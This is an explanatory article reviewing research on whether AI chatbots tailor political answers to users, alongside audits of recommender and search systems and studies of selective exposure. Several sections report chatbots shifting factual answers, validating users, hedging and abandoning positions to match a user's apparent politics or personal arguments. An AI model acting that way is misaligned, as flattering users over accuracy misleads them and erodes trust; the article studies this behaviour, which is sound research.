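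The study's most persuasive evidence comes from identical factual questions that the researchers asked at the end of each session. One was whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave an explicit "no" in more than 85% of its answers to centrist and liberal personas, but in about 60–70% of its answers to the most conservative one. Grok's rate fell from about 75% for liberal personas to 65%. Most of the remaining answers either mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before reporting that investigations had found no evidence, or denied only "widespread" fraud.

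On other facts, the chatbots' answers varied little with the persona. In over 90% of answers to nearly every persona, both chatbots rejected the idea that vaccines do more harm than good, and ChatGPT blamed human activity for global warming in its answers to every persona. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt their answers when a question leaves room for hedging. Requests for numbers seem to leave more room than open questions do. When the researchers asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, the answers varied with the persona more widely across the three subjects.

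The chatbots also adapted their recommendations, suggesting more conservative news outlets to conservative personas and more liberal ones to liberal personas, although Grok suggested Fox News to a wider range of users than ChatGPT did. Non-political recommendations varied too, with extremely liberal personas getting more suggestions for health-food and vegan restaurants. The researchers raise the possibility that such cultural stereotypes came from the chatbots' training data rather than from any explicit political intent.

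### Real conversations and invented personalities

Jain and colleagues used a more natural source of information, two weeks of everyday chats from 38 students. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, including abortion, taxes and immigration. The models answered once with the student's chats as context and once without. Students saw the two answers side by side and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each reflected their own political views.

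Adding the chats made no significant difference on its own (an estimated +0.18 points for Claude and −0.04 for GPT). But the answers did move toward the views of students whose politics the model had worked out. Students rated the model's description of their views from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if it declined to guess. Each extra point of accuracy went with 0.20 points more similarity for Claude and 0.12 for GPT. So a student whom the model described very accurately got answers closer to their views than one whose politics it declined to guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT.

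These effects are modest on a four-point scale, and they are based on 38 people who rated both the model's insight and its answers. Students rated the two answers differently in 48% of pairs, but some of those differences may be ordinary variation between answers rather than personalization. The study had no second context-free answer for comparison, so it did not subtract that variation as the Princeton design does.

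The same study shows how much the form of the information matters. In a separate test, five models gave advice on ten personal conflicts in which a Reddit community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of context added to the share of answers that found no fault with the user. The unrelated chats were synthetic conversations with no details about the user.

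| Model | No context (share) | Unrelated chats | The user's own chats | Memory profile of the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | not significant | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |

For Gemini, someone else's chats had three-quarters as much effect as the user's own. Long context seems to make some models more agreeable whatever it contains. Memory profiles had much larger effects, but they came with an instruction to personalize, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the information in the profiles. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the user's chats or the profile. These results concern personal advice rather than politics, so they are more relevant to the method than to Ana's tax question.

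Kelley and Riedl removed politics altogether. They gave nine models invented personas made up of age, gender, education, personality traits and the like, and an AI judge compared each personalized reply with a generic one. Their metrics separate how a reply sounds from what it concedes:

- Emotional validation is how far the reply affirms the user's feelings, and hedging is how indirect or deferential it is.
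- Framing acceptance is whether the reply takes the user's description of the problem for granted.
- Openness is how receptive the reply is to the user's position in a debate.
- The flip rate is how often a model abandons the position it was defending.

For the first three bullets, 50% means that personalization made no difference. In moral disputes, the personalized reply was more validating in 63.8% of comparisons and hedged more in 68.3%. It was more accepting of the user's framing in only 50.9%, and the measure of who was to blame was 50.3%, so the models became gentler without changing their verdicts. When users asked for open-ended advice, framing acceptance fell to 26.8%, meaning that personalized replies challenged the user's account of the problem more often than generic ones.

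Debates showed the opposite pattern. The researchers had a model defend a position, such as the merits of biofuels, and then had the user strongly disagree. In 72.6% of comparisons, the model's next reply was more open to the user's view when the objection came with a persona. Tests on one model ruled out the extra text as the cause, since neutral filler gave 50.0% while demographic details alone gave 83.5%.

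Such percentages measure how often a difference occurs, not how large it is. A persona that made every reply very slightly more open could score close to 100%. The flip rate is a stricter test, and the persona alone had no significant effect on it over ten rounds of argument. Rebuttals that drew on invented personal experience significantly raised the odds of a flip, to about 2.4 times the odds with generic rebuttals. If this carries over to politics, a user who argues from her own life influences an assistant more than a profile does.

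### How far to trust an AI judge

Most of these results depend on a language model, the judge, to score answers. Some of the judge's errors do little harm in the Princeton design. If the judge scores inconsistently, the two memory-off answers will also differ for that reason, and the subtraction removes much of the resulting gap. If it places every answer half a point too far left, the difference between memory-on and memory-off answers stays the same. This bias would be serious, however, for a claim about where a model stands overall, such as whether it falls left or right of a midpoint.

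Inconsistent scoring makes a result smaller when measured in standard deviations, because it adds to the spread of the scores. If half of the variance in the Princeton ratings were scoring error, the 0.10 SD shift would be about 0.14 SD of true slant (0.10 / √0.5). The shift in points would not change.

Judging errors are most worrying if they vary with the user. Suppose Ben hunts, and ChatGPT, with memory on, uses hunting permits as an example in an answer about land policy. A judge that associates hunting with Republicans might score this answer further right than the one without memory, even if the arguments were the same. The difference in style alone would then produce the pattern that the audit found. Personal details could also reveal which answers used memory, so the judging may not be fully blind. Using judges from two companies guards against the quirks of one model, including any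 bias GPT-6.1 has toward ChatGPT's wording, but it offers less protection against associations that both models learned from similar text.

Tests on related tasks give some idea of how accurate AI judges are. Jain and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of 300 advice answers, when it only had to decide whether the answer suggested any fault. Rating slant on a seven-point scale is harder. Bisbee and colleagues had GPT-4o guess a simulated user's identity from the user's opening statement. It usually distinguished liberals, centrists and conservatives, but it confused the two kinds of conservative and labeled some statements by the extreme conservative as extreme liberal. Judges that compare two answers also tend to favor the one they read first, so Kelley and Riedl randomized the order.

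Researchers can also measure slant by asking users how they perceive it, as in research described by Stanford GSB. Hall, one of the researchers, says this approach could help companies build more broadly trusted models. Perceived slant matters for trust, but Ana and Ben may disagree about the same text, so measuring it requires raters from both parties. The students in the study by Jain and colleagues instead rated how similar answers were to their own views, so a balanced answer could score well with a moderate and badly with an activist.

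### Why the results differ

| Study | How the user's politics reached the model | Users | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Information Technology Policy | Whatever ChatGPT's memory contained | 160 account holders | 0.10 SD toward the user's side |
| Jain and colleagues | Two weeks of everyday chats | 38 students | No overall shift; 0.24–0.4 points of 4 where the model understood the user's politics |
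| Kelley and Riedl | Not at all; personas gave demographics and personality | Simulated | More openness in debates, firmer replies to requests for advice |
| Bisbee and colleagues | Through arguments in the conversation | Simulated | Convergence in 60–90% of conversations |
| Campinas team, in La Banca | Stated outright | Simulated | All 21 models moved toward the user |

The clarity of the political cue explains much of the pattern. Models adapted when the user's side was clear, and the study that measured how well models understood their users found adaptation only where they understood them. Most people's chats are about writing, schoolwork and household problems, so many accounts in the Princeton audit may have contained few political clues. If memory changed answers little for most users and more for those whose politics were obvious, the average effect would be small. *Prioritize Economy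 or Climate Action?* supports this reading, since it found that ChatGPT's answers shifted with politically revealing remarks.

Simulated users also enlarge the effect because they write more coherently, hold more consistent opinions and keep arguing longer than real users do. Bisbee and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as an upper limit, and they found the strongest adaptation to the most extreme personas. Ben's mixture of views, such as opposing a business tax while supporting the local bus service, would give a model less to match.

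The software also affects how much answers vary, though the direction is harder to predict. Researchers often query models through a programming interface, which leaves out the company's instructions, web search and memory system. Jain and colleagues could not test commercial memory this way, so they built a simple version. A real product might adapt less because the company has instructed it to be balanced or because it draws on the same news reports for everyone. It might adapt more because it has years of chats to draw on, compared with the students' two weeks of chats.

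Finally, the studies measured different things, so the large percentages and the small shift in slant could describe the same assistant. For example, a chatbot that tells every user "that's an understandable concern" before giving the same balanced summary would score close to zero on the Princeton measure but might lose every argument in a persuasion test.

None of these studies isolated the effect of the cue's clarity in real accounts, for example by having the same people ask a question neutrally and then again after stating their opinion. Without such a test, the best estimate depends on the conversation. Memory will probably change the slant of Ana's answer very little if she asks one neutrally worded question about taxes. She should expect considerably more agreement if she has spent an hour arguing for a wealth tax in the same chat, because that is closer to what the simulated partisans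 did.

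## What audits of feeds, video sites and search engines found

Assistants adapt most to users who make their politics clear, so it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the system and how much from the user. Researchers have worked on the same problem in recommender systems for more than a decade. If Ben's YouTube homepage fills with videos against taxes, the recommender may have steered him toward them, or it may be responding to an interest he already had. To separate the two, researchers would need to know what Ben would have watched without the recommendations, which nobody can observe directly.

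### Three ways to audit a recommender

| Design | What researchers record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts | What the system recommends to software that watches or scrolls by a fixed rule | How recommendations respond to a viewing history, because the accounts differ in little else | Whether real people have such histories or follow the recommendations |
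| Browsing records | What consenting users see and click, usually through a browser extension | How much congenial or extreme content people meet in ordinary use, and how they reach it | What the same people would have seen under a different system |
| Platform data | What the company's servers log for millions of users | Each stage, from what friends posted to what the feed displayed to what users clicked | Anything the company withholds, and outsiders can rarely check the rest |

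Many of these audits, whatever their design, measure a source's slant by the politics of its audience. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, for example, a Facebook classifier scored US adult users from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and each page's score averaged those of the people who followed it or shared its content. The study covered 231 million monthly users, so random error is negligible, but a hunting-safety page followed mostly by conservatives would count as conservative whatever its content. "Congenial" in these studies therefore often means popular with the user's own side.

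### YouTube's recommendations and YouTube's viewers

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues used 100,000 automated accounts in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). Each account watched 100 videos from one political category, for 30 seconds each. The categories ranged from very left to very right. The software then recorded the homepage and followed the "up next" suggestion 20 times in a row.

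The homepage videos clearly tended to match the accounts' politics. The top video was very left for 58% of the very-left accounts and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. Across the eight videos visible without scrolling, the shares fell to 33.6% and 48%. The top video was right or very right for about 16% of very-left accounts, and left or very left for about 8% of very-right accounts.

The evidence for a gradual slide is weaker. After 20 steps, the very-right accounts were getting 37% more very-right videos than were in the randomly chosen starting videos, while the very-left accounts saw no lasting rise. But the increase on the right was already 70% at the first step, so it looks more like an immediate response to the accounts' history than a gradual slide. The videos that matched the accounts' politics also became only slightly more extreme. On a scale from −1 to +1, their average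 slant moved from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left and from +0.77 to +0.79 on the right. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), a preprint of the same audit, found slightly larger shifts and called the recommendations "increasingly radical". The published version says the changes were small.

Haroon and colleagues also checked for channels that appeared on lists of problematic channels. The lists included conspiracy theorists and white nationalists, but also some socialist and religious conservative channels. Listed channels never made up more than 2.5% of recommendations at any step, yet 36% of the accounts encountered at least one. Both figures can be true because the chance of encountering one grows with the number of steps. If each of 20 steps independently has a 2% chance of turning up such a channel, the chance of encountering at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰,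 or about 33%.

These findings describe what YouTube offers a viewer who watches only one kind of politics and accepts every suggestion. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) studied what actual viewers do in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*. They recruited 1,181 Americans, weighted the sample to resemble the adult population, and used a browser extension to record the videos participants watched and the recommendations beside them from July to December 2020. They sorted political channels into "alternative" channels, such as those of Joe Rogan and Candace Owens, and "extremist" channels, such as that of the white supremacist David Duke.

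Only 6% of participants watched any extremist videos, and 0.6% of all participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on them. People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of the views of extremist videos. About half of those views came from links outside YouTube, but 42% of views of mainstream news videos did too, so outside links explain less of the extremist viewing than subscriptions do.

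The researchers then gave the "rabbit hole" a strict definition and counted how many participants ever met each condition in turn:

1. The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video (7.3% of participants).
2. The video was from a more extreme type of channel than the one they had been watching (5.4%).
3. They did not subscribe to the recommended channel (4.7%).
4. They did not subscribe to any channel of that type (3.0%).

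Visits that met all four conditions made up 0.01% of video visits. This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube was radicalizing ordinary viewers in large numbers in late 2020. The recommender may still have contributed to radicalization. Three percent of a site with some 250 million US users is several million people, and nearly half of the recommendations shown beside alternative videos were for other alternative videos. Some subscribers may also have found their channels through recommendations before the study began. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 to promote borderline material less, and Chen and colleagues note that susceptible viewers may have been radicalized by then.

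### Counterfactual bots

Haroon and colleagues had no real viewers to compare with their software, and Chen and colleagues could not tell where their viewers would have ended up by following recommendations alone. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) combined the two designs by pairing each real viewer with an automated double.

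1. They started from 15 months of desktop browsing by 87,988 Americans and picked 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each. Of these, 32 were centrist and 93 were heavy in far-right content.
2. Four bots, each logged in to its own account, watched the first 60 videos of one person's history. At this point YouTube had the same information about all four.
3. One bot went on to watch the next 60 videos that the person had really watched. The other three followed rules: take the top sidebar suggestion, take a random sidebar suggestion, or take a random video from the homepage.
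4. The researchers scored the political slant of each path and subtracted:

user's preference = partisanship of the real path − partisanship of the rule-following path

Suppose Ben's next 60 videos average 0.20 to the right, while those of the bot that accepts every top suggestion average 0.12 (invented scores). Ben's preference is the difference, 0.08, meaning that he chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have recommended. If the bot had averaged 0.25, his preference would be negative, meaning that the recommendations would have taken him further right than his own choices did.

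The result was positive for all three rules. The paths barely differed for centrists, but the gap grew with the amount of far-right content in the shared history. Each extra far-right video was associated with a gap 0.002 to 0.003 wider, so 20 extra videos corresponded to an increase of 0.04 to 0.06, at least half the standard deviation across videos (0.08). An additional experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results. Viewers who had just watched a burst of far-right videos went on to watch more of them, but bots that shared the burst and then followed recommendations watched fewer than the viewers did, which suggests that the viewers' own changing interests explain the difference.

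Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommendations have, if anything, a moderating role, which is compatible with Haroon's congenial homepages. An account that has watched only very-right videos and then finds one in the top spot 65.5% of the time is getting content that is congenial but more moderate than its own history. "Moderating" here means less partisan than a heavy partisan's own choices, and almost any recommender that mixes in popular music and sport would meet that standard. YouTube had probably recommended some of those 60 videos to the person at the time, so the real path isn't free of the algorithm either. The experiment shows what passive viewing would add to a person's existing habits, but it can't show how those habits formed.

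A second experiment measured how long old interests affect recommendations. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. The sidebar became indistinguishable from a centrist's within about 30 videos of the switch. The homepage still showed a few far-right videos after 90, and adjusted more slowly when the far-right history was 120 videos long.

These results were collected in early 2023 on desktop computers, with viewing speeded up, and they don't settle what YouTube did before 2019. A 2022 survey of research on the site, *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content*, concluded that the recommender could lead users to problematic material. Studies disagree about the direction of any overall political lean. Haroon's accounts, which were not logged in, got disproportionately right-leaning recommendations, whereas *YouTube’s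 recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 logged-in bots and found a left lean. The two teams also classified videos differently, so neither finding is reliable enough to base conclusions on.

### Search results shown and search results clicked

Google Search is the closest of these systems to an assistant, because the user starts with a question. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, saved the results pages that appeared on participants' screens in two US election years, collecting 105,327 pages from 276 people in 2018 and 227,659 from 459 people in 2020. Each news site had a score from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to +1, if only Republicans did. The figures below are the gaps between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

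| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in the results Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News in the results people followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| News in all their browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap in the results Google showed was slightly larger than the distance between the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* on the same scale, while the gap in all browsing equaled the distance between Fox News and Breitbart. Differences in age, other demographics and the wording of searches accounted for much of the gap in results, so Google could have done little to tailor news to users' parties.

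Users' politics can still affect their search results through the words they choose. Someone who types "tax relief" may see different sites from someone who types "tax the rich", even without personalization. Robertson and colleagues scored whole sites, so they could have missed differences between articles on the same site. Their audit also predates the AI summaries that now appear above the links.

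### Facebook's ranking, friends and clicks

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic) used Facebook's own logs to track national, political and world news in the feeds of 10.1 million US users between July 2014 and January 2015. The researchers worked for Facebook, and all of the users had stated their ideology on their profiles, which most people don't do.

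Users' friends shared less opposing news than random users would have, especially among liberals. If liberals had received news from random users, about 45% of it would have come from the other side, but only 24% of the stories their friends shared did. For conservatives, the figures were 40% and 35%. Ranking then made opposing stories 8% less likely to appear than congenial ones for liberals, and 5% less likely for conservatives. Users' clicks narrowed the mix further, by 6% for liberals and 17% for conservatives. The paper concludes that individual choice limited exposure more than the algorithm did. This clearly holds for conservatives, but it holds for liberals only if choosing friends counts as choosing news. According to Facebook's (2015) summary for all these users combined, opposing stories made up 29.5% of what friends shared, 28.9% of what people saw and 24.9% of what they clicked.

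*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) measured segregation, meaning how much the news differed between liberals and conservatives, among 208 million US users during the 2020 election. Segregation was high in the posts users could have seen, higher in the posts they did see, and highest in the posts they engaged with. Part of the news on the site had an almost entirely conservative audience, with no liberal equivalent. This part contained most of the stories that Facebook's fact-checkers had rated false.

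An increase in segregation from potential to actual exposure would implicate the algorithm, but researchers dispute whether there was one. Messing pointed out in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023) that the increase appears when researchers score whole websites but not in the overall results for individual pages. Page-level scoring is more precise, because site-level scoring treats a YouTube video shared by liberals and a different one shared by conservatives as the same source. González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the overall figure hides two opposing effects: ranking increased segregation in posts from users and pages, and greatly reduced it in posts from groups. Both sides accept that pattern but disagree about how much the increases matter. The safest reading is that ranking had no large net effect on segregation in 2020, and that its effect depended on where the posts came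 from.

Two facts limit how widely these results apply. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimates that only about 18% of what users could see on Facebook was political. Since 2020, the company has also added posts that its algorithm picks from outside the user's network, so friends probably filter less of the feed than they used to.

### Engagement ranking on Twitter and TikTok

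A feed can favor partisan content without favoring the reader's own side. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter (now X) in February 2023, when its feed ranked posts by how likely the user was to reply, repost or linger. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the top ten tweets from that feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed, then had the user rate all of them in random order. The chronological feed already reflects whom a person follows, so the difference between the two feeds isolates the effect of the ranking.

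Ranking raised both partisanship and hostility toward political opponents by 0.24 SD. Partisanship here means distance from the center in either direction, so an infuriating post from the other side counts as much as a pleasing one from the user's own. The anger expressed in political tweets rose by 0.75 SD. Users didn't especially want this material, rating the political tweets that the algorithm picked 0.18 SD lower than those in the chronological feed.

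One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-sorting about 20 tweets per user according to that user's ratings. Anger and partisanship fell, mostly because tweets from the other side disappeared, along with attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. With more posts to choose from, a real platform might find civil ones from opponents that users would welcome. The result still bears on AI assistants, because developers train them on similar ratings. A system that satisfies people's stated wishes can be calmer and also more in line with their existing views.

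Twitter staff and academics had earlier run an experiment on about 2 million users. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), the experiment found that ranking amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups. Both studies predate X and provide little evidence about its present feed.

TikTok users choose less of what they see than users of the other sites, because the "For You" page doesn't depend on friends or subscriptions. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) completed 323 week-long runs with automated accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Partisan accounts spent one day watching up to 400 videos from one party's supporters and the next six watching whatever TikTok recommended.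 The accounts received more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks. Three language models classified the videos from their transcripts, which existed for about a quarter of the recommendations.

Both Democratic and Republican accounts got more content from their own side than neutral accounts did, and the amount grew as the election approached. Republican accounts got about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more from the opposing side, most of it attacking Democrats. Likes, views and other public popularity measures did not explain this imbalance.

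Ibrahim and colleagues do not attribute the skew to a rule in the algorithm. Republican supporters may have posted more videos of the kind that TikTok spreads. The starting videos also differed, because 8 of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok may treat a senator's fans and an influencer's fans differently. The accounts were also all new, posed as 22- to 24-year-olds, and never left for another app as a bored user might. Still, the audit establishes that in 2024 a few hundred videos were enough to change the politics of a TikTok feed, which users have few other ways to shape.

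### From selecting posts to writing answers

These audits' methods apply to AI assistants more readily than their results do. A convincing audit needs a baseline that already reflects the user's own choices, such as a chronological feed or the sequence of videos a real viewer watched. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT used answers given with memory turned off as its baseline. Auditors also need samples large enough to include rare users. If heavy users of political chat are as rare as the 0.6% of viewers who did most of the extremist watching on YouTube, a sample of 160 accounts would include about one.

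Tailoring may last longer when an assistant saves notes about its users. YouTube's sidebar adjusted to new interests within about 30 videos because it responds to recent behavior. But a saved note that Ben opposes business taxes doesn't necessarily fade when he spends a month asking about gardening.

The deeper difference is that a recommender selects from what other people wrote, while an assistant writes the answer. When Ana searches for tax policy, she sees links with publishers' names. She may ignore the business paper's headline, but she knows it exists. If an assistant leaves out the argument about investment, nothing shows her that it is missing. She also loses a cue about the source. Most people know to discount a partisan channel, but an assistant gives a slanted answer in the same even tone it uses for a recipe.

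Feeds and search engines can select only from content that already exists, and few TikTok creators make videos for a union member who wants higher taxes on wealth but lower taxes on small shops. An assistant can write the case for exactly that mix of views on request. Its answers are also harder to audit. Researchers can score a website by who shares it, but only one user sees a tailored answer, so a person or a model has to read it and judge its slant.

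Facebook users clicked on only 7% of the serious news in their feeds, and conservatives in particular tended to skip stories from the other side. A balanced answer can counter this selective exposure by putting the opposing argument in the paragraph the user is already reading, where it is much harder to skip than a headline.

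## What people choose to read and ask

Showing people the opposing case helps only if they are willing to read it. Research on selective exposure suggests that many would rather not, but estimates of their reluctance depend on how researchers measure it.

### Measuring the preference for agreement

The classic method is a forced choice. Researchers ask people for their view on an issue such as abortion, offer them a list of articles, half supporting that view and half opposing it, and count how many of each they pick. Everyone chooses from the same list, so differences in what is available can't explain the result. But people outside a laboratory can also ignore politics, and real headlines rarely make it so clear which side an article takes.

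Surveys ask people what they usually read or watch. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) cites a 2004 Pew survey in which 34% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats said they regularly watched Fox News. Surveys capture long-term habits, but they depend on accurate memories and honest answers. Browsing records avoid that problem, but they can include visits people made only because a friend posted a link.

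In a 2009 study, Shanto Iyengar and Kyu Hahn isolated the effect of a news source on what people choose to read. They had people choose between headlines that were the same for everyone but randomly carried the logo of Fox News, CNN, NPR or the BBC. Republicans and conservatives favored stories with the Fox logo and avoided those from CNN and NPR. Democrats and liberals avoided Fox and divided their choices between CNN and NPR. The pattern held even for stories about travel and crime, so people were using the logo as a shortcut and not just looking for arguments they agreed with.

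### When people want the other side

Hart and colleagues pooled 300 samples, which *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* reports came from 91 studies. Most were laboratory experiments with university students. On average, people preferred information that agreed with their existing views by 0.36 standard deviations, but the preference varied widely with the circumstances.

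| Circumstances | Preference for congenial information (SD) |
|---|---|
| All samples | 0.36 |
| Political topics | 0.46 |
| Topics tied to lasting values / other topics | 0.51 / 0.24 |
| Closed-minded people / open-minded people | 0.69 / 0.11 |
| People unsure of their view / people confident in it | 0.45 / 0.23 |
| Articles of low quality | 0.00 |
| Opposing information more useful for the task | −0.39 |

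Hart and colleagues convert the overall average into an odds ratio of 1.92. *Preference-driven biases* interprets this as 1.92 supporting articles for every opposing one, but an odds ratio is not a ratio of counts. If people pick half of the articles on offer, an odds ratio of 1.92 means that they pick about 58% of the supporting ones and 42% of the opposing ones, or roughly 1.4 to 1. That is a clear preference, but people still pick many opposing articles.

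The pattern fits two motives. People want to defend views that matter to them, especially if they doubt that they could answer a challenge. They also want information that helps them do something. The negative number in the last row means that people preferred the opposing side, as they did when experimenters told them to expect a debate. This result comes from only 11 samples, but it makes sense. If Ben has to speak against a business tax at a council hearing, the most useful thing an assistant can give him is the best case for the tax.

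These comparisons mix studies that differ in many ways, but the patterns for values, open-mindedness, confidence, quality and usefulness also appeared within studies that varied those conditions directly. The age of the evidence is a bigger limitation. The median study dates from 1981, when people usually chose an article by picking a title from a short printed list.

### Seeking agreement without avoiding disagreement

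People may prefer articles they agree with because they seek agreement, avoid disagreement, or both. R. Kelly Garrett tested these explanations separately by tracking 727 readers of partisan news sites as they chose stories. Readers were more likely to open a story if they expected it to support their opinion, but only marginally less likely to if they expected it to challenge their opinion. He found no sign that they stopped reading a story because they disagreed with something in it.

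A balanced answer from an assistant would drive users away if they were mainly avoiding disagreement. But if they are mainly seeking agreement, the answer can include the other side's case without driving many of them away, as long as it also states their own side's case well.

Most people's everyday reading is less partisan than experiments with forced choices would suggest. In a 2021 study of Americans' browsing records, Andrew Guess found that most Democrats and Republicans had fairly moderate news diets, with mainstream news sites and portals making up about a quarter of them. The two parties' distributions of average slant overlapped by nearly 65% in 2015 and roughly 50% in 2016. At 65% overlap, 65 of every 100 Democrats could be paired with a Republican whose diet had the same average slant. A small group of partisans accounted for a disproportionate share of the visits to slanted sites.

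These findings are compatible with a real preference for agreement. People who spend most of their online time on shopping, sport and email make few political choices, so a moderate preference has few chances to affect what they read. Browsing data can also hide selectivity, because a Democrat and a Republican who visit the same site may read different articles there.

### How beliefs shape a search

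Asking an assistant differs from choosing an article because the user writes the request and may build a belief into it without noticing. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this, mostly of web searches. The narrow search effect occurs when people phrase searches in line with what they already believe and a search engine that aims for relevance returns pages that match the phrasing.

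To test the first part, the researchers asked 768 people about six subjects, including nuclear energy, crime rates and caffeine, and had them write a search to learn more. Depending on the subject, between 9% and 34% of the searches leaned one way. People's searches tended to lean toward their existing beliefs, but the correlations were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In a similar study about the health effects of foods, only 8% of people said they had worded their search to confirm what they believed, so most of the bias was probably unintentional.

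For the second part, Leung and Urminsky assigned opposite searches at random. People who searched Google for "nuclear energy is good" ended up 1.39 SD more favorable to it than people who searched for "nuclear energy is bad". On the other five subjects, the gap ranged from 0.29 to 1.08 SD. In a follow-up on caffeine, everyone saw the same results, supposedly from different searches, and the gap disappeared. This shows that people's views changed because of the pages they found, not the words they had typed.

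The researchers repeated the test with answers from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The gap on nuclear energy was 0.50 SD, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. That acknowledgement may explain why the gap was smaller than with Google, but the two experiments had different participants, so the comparison is rough.

Randomly assigning people to search in opposite directions shows the effect of those searches, but not how much the searches people choose themselves matter. A further experiment, with 751 people, was closer to ordinary use. Half of them researched caffeine with a search of their own, and the other half searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each extra point of initial belief predicted 0.64 points of final belief among people who used their own search, and 0.55 among those who used the broad one. The broad search therefore slightly weakened the link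 between people's initial and final beliefs.

### One tax, two questions

An assistant can narrow its answers in the same way without storing anything about the user. Suppose Ana and Ben each open a new chat with memory turned off:

- Ana asks, "Why would a wealth tax make the economy fairer?"
- Ben asks, "Why would a wealth tax drive investment abroad?"

The most relevant answer to Ana explains how concentrated wealth is and what the revenue could pay for. The most relevant answer to Ben explains how owners move assets and why some governments worry about it. Both answers could be accurate and well sourced, but each reader would get only one side of the case. In the earlier notation, the words of the question are part of w_<t, the text that the model continues, so the answers can differ even if U is empty.

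Turning off memory has no effect on this. The Princeton audit could not detect it because researchers, not participants, worded the questions. The total difference between the answers that Democrats and Republicans get in daily use could therefore be larger than the small shift the audit found.

Users are unlikely to correct the problem themselves. In a small study by Leung and Urminsky, prompting some people to run a second search did not weaken the link between their initial and final beliefs. Another group had to consider, before searching, how the opposite search might have affected them. This reduced the gap between people assigned to search for caffeine's benefits and those assigned to search for its risks from 1.67 points to 0.87.

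Broader answers are more promising. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. One version gave the most relevant answer to each question, and the other covered pros, cons and several perspectives within the same 250-word limit. People who got the broad answers ended up with more positive beliefs about aging minds (an average rating of 3.98, against 3.40) and found the answers just as useful and relevant. The researchers interpret this as greater belief updating, but the comparison is between final beliefs, so they are assuming that people started out more pessimistic.

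Few of the topics in these studies divide people by party, and Leung and Urminsky expect broader results to have less effect on people with strong political views. Broader results can also be unhelpful to someone with a good reason to want only one side. If Ana is writing a flyer, she needs the case for the tax and may already know the case against it. Her question doesn't show whether she is writing the flyer or deciding what she thinks of the tax.

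### Which answers partisans prefer

Surveys of Americans suggest that most partisans would accept a balanced answer, but the surveys differ on whether partisans like it best. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall ran one of the largest, in which 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Hall reports in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* that Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans preferred the reverse, but both liked neutral answers most. Prompting the models to be neutral also raised users' reported satisfaction.

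In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall compares the quality ratings of answers that evaluators saw as slanted one way, slanted the other way or unslanted. This comparison may exaggerate the appeal of neutrality, because people often mistake agreement for accuracy. An evaluator who agrees with an answer may judge it both excellent and unslanted, and that rating would then count as support for neutral answers.

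*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by deciding each answer's side in advance. The researchers took 200 questions from Reddit on 20 issues and had GPT 5.4 write answers for one side, for the other side and for both. The balanced version gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. The researchers then showed 7,434 Americans randomly chosen answers, including the ordinary answers of five models, without revealing their source.

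On average, approval of balanced answers was less than 10% lower than approval of answers that took the participant's side, and it differed by less than 5% between the two sides. So these participants liked agreement slightly more than balance, the reverse of what Hall reports. Stray and colleagues also found that people who approved of an answer tended to call it fair and unbiased, a tendency that would inflate the ratings of "neutral" answers in the other survey.

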